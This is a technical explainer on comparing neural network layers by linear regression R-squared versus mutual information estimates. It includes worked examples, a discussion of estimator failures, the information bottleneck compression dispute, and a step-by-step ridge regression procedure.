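# Linear prediction between neural network activations as a baseline for mutual information estimates

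## What it means to predict one part of a network from another

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Linear prediction measures how well the activations at one place in the network predict those at another. One fits a linear map from the first set to the second and reports R-squared, the share of the second set's variance that the map predicts on inputs not used in the fit. An alternative is mutual information, a quantity from information theory that covers every kind of statistical dependence but is much harder to estimate from a finite sample.

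Some researchers want such measurements to find modules, which are groups of units that function together. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) gives correlation between neuron activations as one of the two usual grounds for grouping units. Other researchers want to follow information through the depth of a network or to compare layers. Comparing layers can help show, for example, whether two networks trained from different random initial weights learn similar representations, which was one of the questions behind *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019).

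### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input, so they change with the input even though the weights stay fixed after training. A layer that outputs 768 numbers has 768 dimensions, and its activations for one input are a point in a 768-dimensional space.

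Transformers, the design behind current language models, add a feature that matters for prediction. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. A series of blocks follows. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what runs through these blocks as the residual stream: at any point in the network it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $u_l$ the output of layer $l$, then

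$$h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_l .$$

Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back through another. The stream only carries information between layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies this description to single neurons in the feed-forward layers, each of which takes its input along one direction of the stream and adds its output along another.

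The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Two neighbouring points in the stream therefore share most of their terms, so we should expect to predict one well from the other.

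### Two tables of numbers

To measure how one place in a network relates to another, a researcher chooses a source, the set of activations to predict from, and a target, the set to predict. The researcher then runs the trained network on *n* inputs and records the source and target activations in separate tables. Each table has *n* rows, one per input in the same order, and one column for each dimension of its activations. Kornblith and colleagues set up the problem this way, after subtracting each column's mean from its entries.

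For example, one of the models in Whipp's *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) is the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, which has 12 blocks and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Whipp ran the frozen model over Wikipedia text in stretches of 128 tokens. For one feed-forward layer at a time, Whipp stored each token's 768 inputs as a row in one table and its 768 outputs as a row in another. Each block gave about 15,000 to 30,000 rows, and Whipp held back the last fifth for testing.

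The source and target can be several layers apart. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) takes the residual stream at one layer as the source and the stream several layers later as the target. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) fits two maps from every layer, one forward to the activations at the output and one back to the embeddings of the input tokens. The backward map predicts earlier values from later ones, which is valid because the fit describes a statistical relation between two tables, regardless of which one the network computed first.

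The source rows' predictions of the target rows can range from perfect, where someone could work out the matching target row from a new source row without running the network, to worthless, where they could do no better than guess the target's average every time.

Predicting one part of a network from another differs from ordinary probing, where the target is a label that people have chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier to predict the class of the input from one layer's activations, without letting the classifier affect the network. In the 2017 conference version, they probed two image classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. In language models, the label is typically a linguistic property, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing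 Classifiers*, a review of the method. In a standard example, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) trains a small classifier to sort a frozen language model's word representations into 17 parts of speech.

A linear probe, in the broad sense, is any linear map trained on frozen activations to predict something. When the target is another set of activations, the network produces both the inputs and the targets. Training data is then easy to collect, because nobody has to annotate text or decide beforehand which property to look for. However, the score is harder to interpret. A probe that identifies the part of speech 95% of the time has a clear interpretation, but knowing that a map predicts 95% of a layer's variance doesn't tell us what the predicted part represents.

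Predicting activations from other activations is also the more recent practice. Kornblith and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no earlier use of linear regression to measure the similarity of network representations, although one group had already trained small "student" networks to match the activations of larger "teacher" networks using a squared-error loss.

### R-squared for a single target number

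It is easiest to begin with one source number *x* and one target number *y*. The variance of *y* is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and it measures how much there is to predict: a target that never changes has a variance of zero. A linear map predicts the target as

$$\hat{y} = a x + b ,$$

with a slope *a* and a constant *b*. With many source numbers, the prediction is a weighted sum of all of them plus a constant. (Mathematicians reserve "linear" for maps without the constant and call this one affine, but the looser usage is common in the literature on probing.)

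Least squares is the rule that chooses the slope and the constant so that the sum of the squared prediction errors is as small as possible. For one source number the solution is

$$a = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - a\bar{x},$$

where the bars denote means. R-squared then compares the squared error that remains with the squared error of always guessing the mean:

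$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2} .$$

Suppose five inputs give source values -2, -1, 0, 1, 2 and target values -3, -1, 0, 1, 3. Both means are zero. The products of source and target add up to 6 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 14, and the squared source values add up to 10, so the slope is 14/10 = 1.4 and the constant is 0.

| Source | Target | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
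|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -3 | -2.8 | -0.2 | 0.04 |
| -1 | -1 | -1.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | -0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.4 and the squared target values add up to 20, so R-squared is 1 - 0.4/20 = 0.98. The line therefore accounts for 98% of the target's variance. Predicting the source from the target instead changes the slope to 0.7 but leaves R-squared at 0.98, because with one number on each side, R-squared equals the square of the correlation coefficient. When the source and target have many dimensions, R-squared is no longer symmetric, and one must also decide how to combine the scores of the separate target numbers.

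This example uses the same five pairs to fit the line and to score it, which makes the score too favourable. With real activations, one fits the map on some rows and computes R-squared on held-out rows. The held-out R-squared is negative when the map does worse than predicting the mean.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in a different currency. The entropy of a variable *X* that takes distinct values with known probabilities is

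$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x),$$

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Only the probabilities enter the formula, so it makes no difference whether the faces carry the words "heads" and "tails" or the numbers 3 and 700.

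Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} .$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after one learns *X*. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report and the coin share about 0.53 bits. A witness who is always right provides the full bit, and one who answers at random provides nothing. A witness who is always wrong also provides the full bit, because a listener who knows this can reverse the answer. Mutual information does not restrict how the listener may use the report.

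This freedom gives mutual information two properties that R-squared lacks. The first is that it measures dependence of any form. For example, if the same five source values are equally likely and the target is the square of the source (4, 1, 0, 1, 4), the best-fitting line is flat and R-squared is zero, although the source completely determines the target. The mutual information is 1.52 bits, the entire entropy of the target.

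Mutual information also stays the same when someone relabels the values of either variable one-to-one. In the first example, with equally likely pairs, the source and the target share log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Cubing the target values turns -3, -1, 0, 1, 3 into -27, -1, 0, 1, 27. Taking cube roots undoes the change, so the mutual information is still 2.32 bits. R-squared drops from 0.98 to 0.83, because the cubed values no longer lie close to a line. Foster and Grassberger (2010) stress in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* that reparametrization alters linear correlation but not mutual information. A relabelling that merges values can lower mutual information but never raise it. Squaring the source in the first example makes -2 and 2 indistinguishable and lowers the mutual information to 1.52 bits.

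Activations vary continuously, so probability densities replace the probabilities in the second form of the definition and an integral replaces the sum. Entropy itself behaves badly in this setting, as Alain and Bengio note: it depends on the scale of the variable and can be negative. Mutual information escapes the scale problem for a reason that the appendix of *Estimating Mutual Information* sets out. A smooth, invertible change of *x* multiplies the joint density by some factor and multiplies the density of *x* alone by the same factor. A change of *y* does the corresponding thing to the joint density and the density of *y*. Inside the logarithm the factors cancel, and outside it the change in the volume element cancels them too. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, prove a more general version, which requires only that the maps be continuous and never send two values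 to one. It even covers maps into a space of more dimensions, such as rolling a line segment up into a spiral. (Their figures are in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Belinkov observes that training an ordinary probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between a layer and a label. This mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy, which for a label with 17 categories is at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. There is no such limit when the target is a continuous activation vector with several hundred dimensions.

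All of these calculations assumed that the probabilities were known, but a researcher with two tables of activations has only a sample. If the five pairs above were a sample of continuous measurements, the naive calculation would give each observed pair a probability of one fifth. It would then return 2.32 bits whenever the five source values were distinct and the five target values were distinct, even if the source and target were unrelated.

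## How mutual information between layers is estimated, and where the estimates fail

A trained network is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. As a result, even the exact mutual information would reveal little about what the layers compute, and collecting more data does not solve this problem. When the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between an input and a layer is usually infinite. When there are finitely many inputs and the layer keeps them distinct, the mutual information equals the entropy of the inputs.

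### Mutual information in a deterministic network

Suppose a source is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a target copies it exactly. If we record both numbers to *k* binary digits, there are 2^*k* equally likely values, and learning the source removes *k* bits of uncertainty about the target. The exact numbers have infinitely many digits, so their mutual information is infinite. The same holds when the target is a smooth, invertible function of the source. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a hidden layer generally shares infinite information with a continuous input unless the network adds noise. A layer that can output only a few different values is an exception, because it can't share more information than its own entropy.

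With finitely many inputs the calculation gives a finite number, but not a more useful one. Suppose the inputs are the 32 possible sequences of five bits, all equally likely. Layers *A* and *B* each produce a different set of activations for every sequence. There are then 32 matching pairs of activations, each with a probability of 1/32, and

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{i=1}^{32} \frac{1}{32}\,\log_2 \frac{1/32}{(1/32)(1/32)} = \log_2 32 = 5 \text{ bits}.$$

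The activation values do not appear in this sum, so the mutual information is still 5 bits if layer *A* copies the five bits and layer *B* has 32 units, one for each sequence, with exactly one on at a time. It can also be 5 bits if *B* belongs to an untrained network. A square matrix of random weights is invertible with probability one, so a network with layers of equal width and an invertible activation function keeps all 32 inputs distinct before training. Mutual information drops below 5 bits only when a layer merges inputs. For example, a layer that keeps only the first bit of the sequence shares 1 bit with *A*.

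Real data sets behave the same way. If no two rows in Whipp's GPT-2 tables were identical, the calculation would give between 13.9 and 14.9 bits for every block, and the differences between blocks would reflect only the number of rows. Replacing one of the layers with a label does not help, because invertible changes to the input do not change mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore measures usable information, which includes only what a chosen set of predictors can extract.

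### Binning and added noise

The oldest fix is binning, which divides each unit's range into intervals and replaces each activation with the number of its interval. Binning merges nearby activations, so the estimate can fall below the entropy of the inputs. It assumes that differences smaller than a bin don't matter.

The bin width then determines the estimate. Suppose a layer with a single unit gives the 32 sequences 32 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Its estimated mutual information with the input is 5 bits with 32 equal bins, 4 bits with 16 bins and 2 bits with 4 bins. If another unit outputs the squares of these values, the true mutual information is still 5 bits, because squaring is invertible on positive numbers. But half of the squares lie below 0.25, so the four bins now hold 16, 7, 5 and 4 values, and the four-bin estimate falls from 2 bits to 1.77. Binned estimates are therefore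 not invariant under relabelling, because they depend on how the activations are spaced.

Wide layers have the opposite problem, because they have far more possible combinations of bins than the data set has inputs. With 30 bins per unit, a layer of 10 units has about 590 trillion combinations. In a data set of a few thousand inputs, nearly every input can easily fall in a combination of its own, and the estimate is then again close to the logarithm of the number of inputs. A layer of 768 units has about 10^231 combinations even with two bins per unit.

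Added noise is a smoother version of the same repair. Instead of the activation *h*, the researcher considers *h* plus a random number that the network never sees. If both are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), with variances $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the formula is

$$I(h;\,h+\varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

For an activation with a variance of 1, this gives:

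| Standard deviation of the noise | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

In a layer of 768 independent units of this kind, changing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the total from about 2,560 bits to about 5,100.

Saxe and colleagues note that binning is approximately equivalent to adding noise of fixed variance after the network has computed the activation. They call both choices somewhat arbitrary, because the network uses neither the bins nor the noise when it runs. They also describe a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but differ in their mutual information with the input. For example, if we multiply the weights into one unit of such a network by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network's output stays the same, but at a noise level of 0.1 the unit's information rises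 from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. Comparing two architectures in bits is therefore partly a comparison of their activation scales. This objection doesn't apply to networks that add noise while they run, because the noise is then part of the network.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins by letting the data set the resolution. The best-known one comes from *Estimating Mutual Information*. For each row, it finds the distance to the *k*-th nearest other row, where *k* is a small number such as 3 and the distance between two rows is the larger of their source distance and their target distance. It then counts how many rows lie closer than this in the source alone ($n_x$) and in the target alone ($n_y$). If the source and target are strongly related, rows that are close in one are close in the other, and the counts stay small. The estimate, in nats, is

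$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle ,$$

where *n* is the number of rows, the angle brackets denote an average over rows, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The method assumes that the probability density hardly changes within each neighbourhood.

This assumption fails for a deterministic relation, where all the probability lies on a thin surface. If the target is an exact copy of the source, both counts are always *k* - 1 and the formula reduces to $\psi(n)-\psi(k)$, which depends only on the number of rows *n* and on *k*. With *k* = 3, the estimate is 8.6 bits for 1,000 rows and 12.0 bits for 10,000, while the true value is infinite.

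High dimension is a further obstacle for both the nearest-neighbour method and binning. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that an accurate estimate needs many more than $(A/a)^K$ samples, where *A* is the range of each coordinate, *a* is the size of the smallest features in the joint density, and *K* is the total number of dimensions in the source and target. If the features are half as wide as the range, ten dimensions require well over 1,000 samples, and two 768-dimensional tables would require more than 10^462. Abdelaleem et al. write that, in practice, the traditional estimators often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total.

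### Estimators that train a neural network

Newer estimators replace the density with a prediction task. They train a second neural network, the critic, to assign a score $T(x,y)$ to a pair of source and target rows. The critic sees matched pairs, in which both rows come from the same input, and shuffled pairs, in which they come from different inputs. A result by Donsker and Varadhan guarantees that every possible critic gives a lower bound:

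$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T(x,y)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big],$$

with the information in nats. Training raises the right-hand side, and the best possible critic would make the two sides equal. The method assumes that the critic is flexible enough to come close to this optimum and that there is enough data to train it without overfitting.

The MINE estimator uses this bound directly. The averages in the formula are over the whole population, but a researcher has to replace them with averages over a sample. Abdelaleem and colleagues explain that, because of this substitution, MINE's estimates vary widely from run to run and are no longer guaranteed to lie below the true value. SMILE, a later variant, limits the critic's scores to a fixed range to reduce the variation.

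InfoNCE, another widely used variant, takes a batch of *B* matched pairs and asks the critic to pick out each source row's true partner from the *B* target rows. Its estimate is

$$\hat{I} = \ln B + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln \frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{T(x_i,y_j)}} .$$

The fraction can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't be positive, and the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. For a batch of 128, the cap is 7 bits. Two layers that keep all their inputs distinct contain enough information to identify every partner, so a good enough critic should reach the cap for any such pair, and the estimate would then depend only on the batch size.

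### A limit set by the sample size

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a cap is unavoidable for one important kind of estimate, a lower bound on the true mutual information that holds with high confidence whatever distribution the sample came from. With *n* samples, no method of computing such a bound can reliably return more than a number on the order of ln *n*.

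A version of the birthday problem shows why. Suppose the target copies the source, so their mutual information equals the source's entropy, and all *n* rows in the sample differ. The source could have astronomically many possible values, but it could also have only 10*n*² equally likely ones, in which case *n* draws would still contain no repeats about 95% of the time. A guarantee that covers every distribution has to cover this case too, so the bound can't exceed log₂(10*n*²). For 30,000 rows, this is about 33 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 360 trillion rows.

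The theorem does not rule out larger estimates that depend on assumptions as well as data. For example, if a researcher assumes that the activations are jointly Gaussian, a formula based on correlations can give thousands of bits.

### What the 2025 tests found

Other researchers had mostly tested neural estimators on small, artificial problems with unlimited data. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested whether they work under more realistic conditions. They generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, so that they knew the true mutual information, and passed the ten variables on each side through a separate fixed random network to produce 500-dimensional data. They gave the estimators a limited number of samples.

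During ordinary training, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value of 4 bits without any visible bend to show when to stop, while the estimate on held-out data rose and then collapsed. They therefore report the training estimate from the point in training at which the held-out estimate peaks. They also split the data into more and more subsets, estimate the information in each, and extrapolate along a straight line to an infinite sample. If the points don't lie close to a line, they advise reporting that the estimate failed.

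With this procedure, 256 samples gave an estimate of 4.12 ± 0.23 bits, and 16,384 samples gave 3.71 ± 0.12. The first estimate is impressive for 500-dimensional data. The second is slightly too low despite the larger sample, which they attribute to a fixed batch size that misses fine detail. On pairs of distorted handwritten digits that shared only the digit's identity, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

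The estimators' success depended on how many underlying variables carried the relation. With the same 4 bits spread over 100 pairs of variables instead of ten, the estimate stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, the estimators recovered nothing meaningful. At a true value of 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near its 7-bit cap, and SMILE greatly overestimated the value as the sample grew. Only a version of SMILE with a randomised, regularised critic remained accurate.

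These are good results for data in which a few noisy variables link the two sides. Neighbouring layers of a network are a much harder case because one layer determines the other exactly, the relation may involve hundreds of dimensions, and the true value is either infinite or fixed by the number of inputs.

### The dispute over compression

The best-known argument about information inside networks depended on these choices. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that training has two phases. In the first, each layer gains information about both the input and the correct label. In the second, which they called compression, it loses information about the input. They proposed that compression explains why deep networks perform well on new data, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. The claim was part of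 a larger theory, the information bottleneck, in which a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code. The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and learned to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. Its units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at -1 and 1, and the code divided this range into 30 equal bins. Saxe and colleagues saw the two reported phases, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function common in practice that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they put 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations during training. Information about the input now rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

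"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" explains the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies the activation function. The binned activation is a deterministic function of the input, so their mutual information is the entropy of the bins. With tanh and a small weight, the activations stay near zero, and they spread over more bins as the weight grows. Once the weight is very large, almost every activation lies close to -1 or 1, so only two bins remain in use and the information falls to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the inputs land in the bin that contains zero while the other half spread over more and more bins, so the information keeps rising. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network seems to compress as its units reach the flat parts of the curve, even though the mutual information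 between the input and the unbinned activation is infinite throughout.

To check whether the small network or the crude bins caused the result, Saxe and colleagues trained larger networks on images of handwritten digits. They used an estimator that models a layer's activations as a mixture of Gaussians, and then a nearest-neighbour estimator. Again, the tanh networks compressed and the ReLU networks did not. Their tests did not support the rest of the 2017 account either. Training on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, produced about as much compression as training on random batches. Networks could also perform well on new data without compressing, or compress without performing well.

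They did find one kind of compression that didn't depend on the activation function in this way. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part. But this happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase, and total information about the input could keep rising. It is still unclear whether networks discard irrelevant detail in general, but the dispute shows that the choice of bins and activation function can produce a curve that looks like a discovery about learning.

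### A research sprint with 5-bit inputs

The 5-bit example has a counterpart in practice, which comes from a research sprint held by SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. The alignment researcher John Wentworth led the sprint and asked teams to make precise an argument for why training finds compressed solutions. The argument is that a network that stores its data efficiently needs fewer of its weights. The other weights can then vary without harming performance, so the region of good solutions is broad, and training is more likely to land in it. One team of three worked on part of this problem, defining what it means for two networks to do the same thing internally.

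The team reasoned that similar computations should pass through matching internal states, and that mutual information between layers could measure how closely those states match. They chose two functions of a 5-bit sequence. The simple one returned the first bit, and the complex one returned a random bit fixed in advance for each of the 32 sequences, so a network could only memorise the answers. They expected networks trained on the complex function to resemble one another more, because there are many ways to copy a bit but perhaps only one way to build a lookup table.

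To calculate probabilities, the team had to decide when two sets of activations counted as the same. They treated them as equal if the average absolute difference per entry was within 0.00001. For two layers *x* and *y*, they then calculated an information ratio,

$$\mathrm{IR}(x,y) = \frac{I(x;y)}{H(x)+H(y)-I(x;y)} ,$$

which is 1 when each layer determines the other. If one layer keeps all 5 bits and the other keeps only 1 of them, the ratio is 1/5. The similarity of two networks was the average ratio over all pairs of layers, one from each network. The team was not satisfied with this score, partly because a network does not get the highest possible score when compared with itself. The average includes pairs of different layers, and these need not hold the same information.

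The team plotted the information that layers shared with the input for 200 networks per function, and the information shared by corresponding layers for 20 networks per function. The networks trained on the simple function seemed able to discard more of the input. In the final layers, the minimum information shared by two networks was slightly higher for the complex function, and the average may have been a few bits higher. The plots for the complex function were also messier. The team found it hard to conclude much from these results. They counted them as evidence against their theory, but as stronger evidence that the experiment was poorly designed, since it tested only proxies for the theory and its prediction. One member added that they had chosen thresholds more or less at random, such as the loss at which a network counted as fully trained, and that these choices might greatly affect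 the information measures.

The arithmetic of the 5-bit example accounts for much of their difficulty. No pair of layers could share more than 5 bits, and every pair that kept the inputs distinct shared exactly 5. With the simple function, a network can drop four of the five bits immediately, whereas a network that memorises random answers has to keep the sequences apart until it has worked out the answer. The plots could show where networks merged inputs, to within the chosen tolerance, but not whether two layers represented the same inputs in a similar way. The team then turned to comparing trained networks with hand-built ones, but had trained only two networks when the sprint ended.

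### What a baseline should offer

A linear fit distinguishes layers that arrange the same information differently, while mutual information treats them as equivalent. The layer that copies the five bits and the layer that has one unit for each sequence share 5 bits in either direction. Predicting the copy from the 32 units gives an R-squared of 1 over all 32 inputs, because each bit is the sum of the 16 units whose sequences have that bit set to 1. Predicting the 32 units from the copy gives an R-squared of only 5/31, or about 0.16, because no weighted sum of the five bits equals 1 for one sequence and 0 for all the others.

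A baseline for an information estimate should take little enough computation to run on every pair of layers. Least squares requires solving one system of linear equations, whereas a neural estimator requires a new training run for each pair and, under the 2025 procedure, many runs on subsets of the data. A baseline should also be reproducible. Two researchers who have the same data and hold out the same rows will get the same least-squares fit, apart from rounding, whereas a critic's result can change with its architecture, its random starting weights and when training stops.

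R-squared should not depend on a bin width or a noise level either. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 leaves R-squared unchanged, but it raised the mutual information for the noisy unit above from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. A linear fit does involve choices, such as how many rows to hold back, but it estimates a finite quantity, and more data makes that estimate more precise. For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, by contrast, the mutual information estimate keeps rising as the bins get narrower.

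Finally, researchers should know in advance how the baseline fails. A linear map's failures, such as the earlier examples with squared and cubed values, are easy to state and to reproduce with a few lines of arithmetic. When a neural estimator stops at 7 bits, it is much harder to tell whether the layers share 7 bits, the batch was too small or the critic was too weak. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that if a neural estimator fails where a linear method succeeds, it is evidently not using all the structure in the data, but they found that researchers rarely report the comparison.

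## Fitting the linear map and computing R-squared

The description "we fitted a linear map" omits most of what another researcher would need to reproduce the score. Which rows are held out, how heavily large weights are penalized, and how target dimensions are combined can each change R-squared by more than its difference between two layers.

### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. The map and its score describe the network on one distribution of inputs, so the inputs should resemble the ones that the conclusion is about. For a source with several hundred dimensions, plan on tens of thousands of rows.
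2. Record both sets of activations. Switch off training-time randomness such as dropout, and note exactly where each set comes from, for example whether the source is the residual stream before or after normalisation.
3. Split by document. Put all the tokens of a document in the same part: training, validation or test.
4. Centre both tables. Compute the mean of each column on the training rows, and subtract it from the training, validation and test rows alike.
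5. Solve for the map in closed form. If $X$ and $Y$ are the centred training tables for the source and the target, the weights are $W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares, and a positive $\lambda$ gives ridge regression.
6. Choose $\lambda$ on the validation rows. Try a wide range, such as powers of ten, and keep the value with the highest validation R-squared.
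7. Score the map once on the test rows. The prediction for a new source row $x$ is $\hat{y} = \bar{y} + (x-\bar{x})W$, with the means from the training rows.

The calculation is fast. With 30,000 rows and 768 source dimensions, forming $X^\top X$ requires about 18 billion multiplications, which take roughly a second on a laptop. This matrix depends only on the source, so a researcher can reuse it for every target layer and every value of $\lambda$.

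### Splitting and centring

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, because they share a topic, repeat the same names and, in a transformer, draw on the same earlier text through attention. If a researcher splits single tokens at random into training and test sets, almost every test token has close neighbours in the training set. A map can then get a higher test R-squared by fitting peculiarities of those documents that would not help with a new one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by fitting ridge regressions on one set of articles and testing them on others.

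The same problem arises whenever different rows are built from the same item. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicts how similar a language model's activations are for two words, so each row is a pair of words. A random split of the pairs would have put most words in both the training and test sets. The regression therefore uses 100,000 pairs of training words and a separate test set of 499,500 pairs, the number that 1,000 words can form.

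Centring can leak information too, because a mean computed over all the rows depends on the test rows. *From Associations to Activations* computes its centring statistics from the training words and applies them to both the training and test words. It also avoids a common method of reweighting word counts because that method would have used totals that included the test words. A leaked mean makes little difference with tens of thousands of rows, but it is easy to avoid.

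Leaving out the constant altogether can be much worse. Suppose the source has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the target is always the source plus 5. A map with a constant predicts the target perfectly. The best map without one predicts that the target equals the source, so it is always off by 5 and its R-squared is 1 - 25/1 = -24. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the error is usually smaller because the map can use a dimension that hardly varies in place of the constant.

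Whipp illustrates how much the sample and the split can matter. For block 10 of GPT-2, the linear map from the inputs of the feed-forward layer to its outputs scored 0.67 in a survey with about 15,000 rows per block and 0.74 in a run with about 30,000. In five-fold cross-validation, which holds back each fifth of the data in turn, it scored 0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between folds. The folds were contiguous stretches of text, because neighbouring windows are correlated. Block 10 was one of the least stable blocks, and the average standard deviation over 36 blocks in three models was 0.024.

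A better way to measure this kind of uncertainty is to resample whole documents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* computes its 95% intervals for correlations this way, from 200 random resamples of the articles. Repeating a fit with different random seeds does not measure this uncertainty. In Whipp's experiments, the seeds changed only the starting weights and the order of the training batches, and the resulting spread was typically 0.001 or less for the small trained networks used for comparison.

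### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error of ordinary least squares, and minimises

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 ,$$

where the double bars with the exponent denote the sum of all squared entries. The penalty is useful because layers often have directions along which the activations barely vary. Least squares can put large weights on such a direction to fit small accidents in the training data, and those weights then do harm on new rows.

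The effect of the penalty is easiest to see along the principal directions of the source, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the source's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. If the squared coordinates of the training rows along one of these directions add up to $s^2$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights for that direction by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda$ = 100, a direction with $s^2$ = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight, a direction with $s^2$ = 100 keeps half, and a direction with $s^2$ = 1 keeps about 1%. Ridge regression therefore discards most of what the weak directions contribute. If the target depends on a weak direction, a smaller penalty will predict the validation data better.

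The penalty makes the result depend on the scale of the source. Multiplying all the activations by 10 multiplies $s^2$ by 100, so $\lambda$ must also be 100 times larger to give the same predictions. Searching over a wide range of penalties corrects for this. If the dimensions differ greatly in scale, a researcher can also standardise them first by dividing each centred column by its standard deviation on the training rows. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* standardises the inputs of each regression and then chooses the penalty by five-fold cross-validation. Each document should also fall entirely within one of those folds.

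### Why gradient descent can stop too early

Many researchers train a linear probe by gradient descent, as they would any network. This method repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a linear map, it eventually reaches the least-squares solution, but it can take an extremely long time.

The difficulty comes from using one step size for all directions. Along a principal direction in which the source has variance *v*, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights by $1-\eta v$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/v$ for the direction with the largest variance, the weights along that direction overshoot further with each step and the fit diverges. The largest variance therefore limits the step size, which makes the steps far too short for directions with small variance.

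Suppose a source has two independent numbers with variances of 10,000 and 1, and the target is 0.01 times the number with the large variance plus 1 times the number with the small variance. Each of the two terms contributes a variance of 1 to the target. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.0001, gradient descent finds the weight 0.01 in a single step. The other weight, whose correct value is 1, grows very slowly:

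| Steps | Weight (correct value 1) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

After 1,000 steps, R-squared rises by less than 0.0001 per step. The error curve looks flat, so a researcher might well stop fitting and conclude that 41% of the target's variance is nonlinear.

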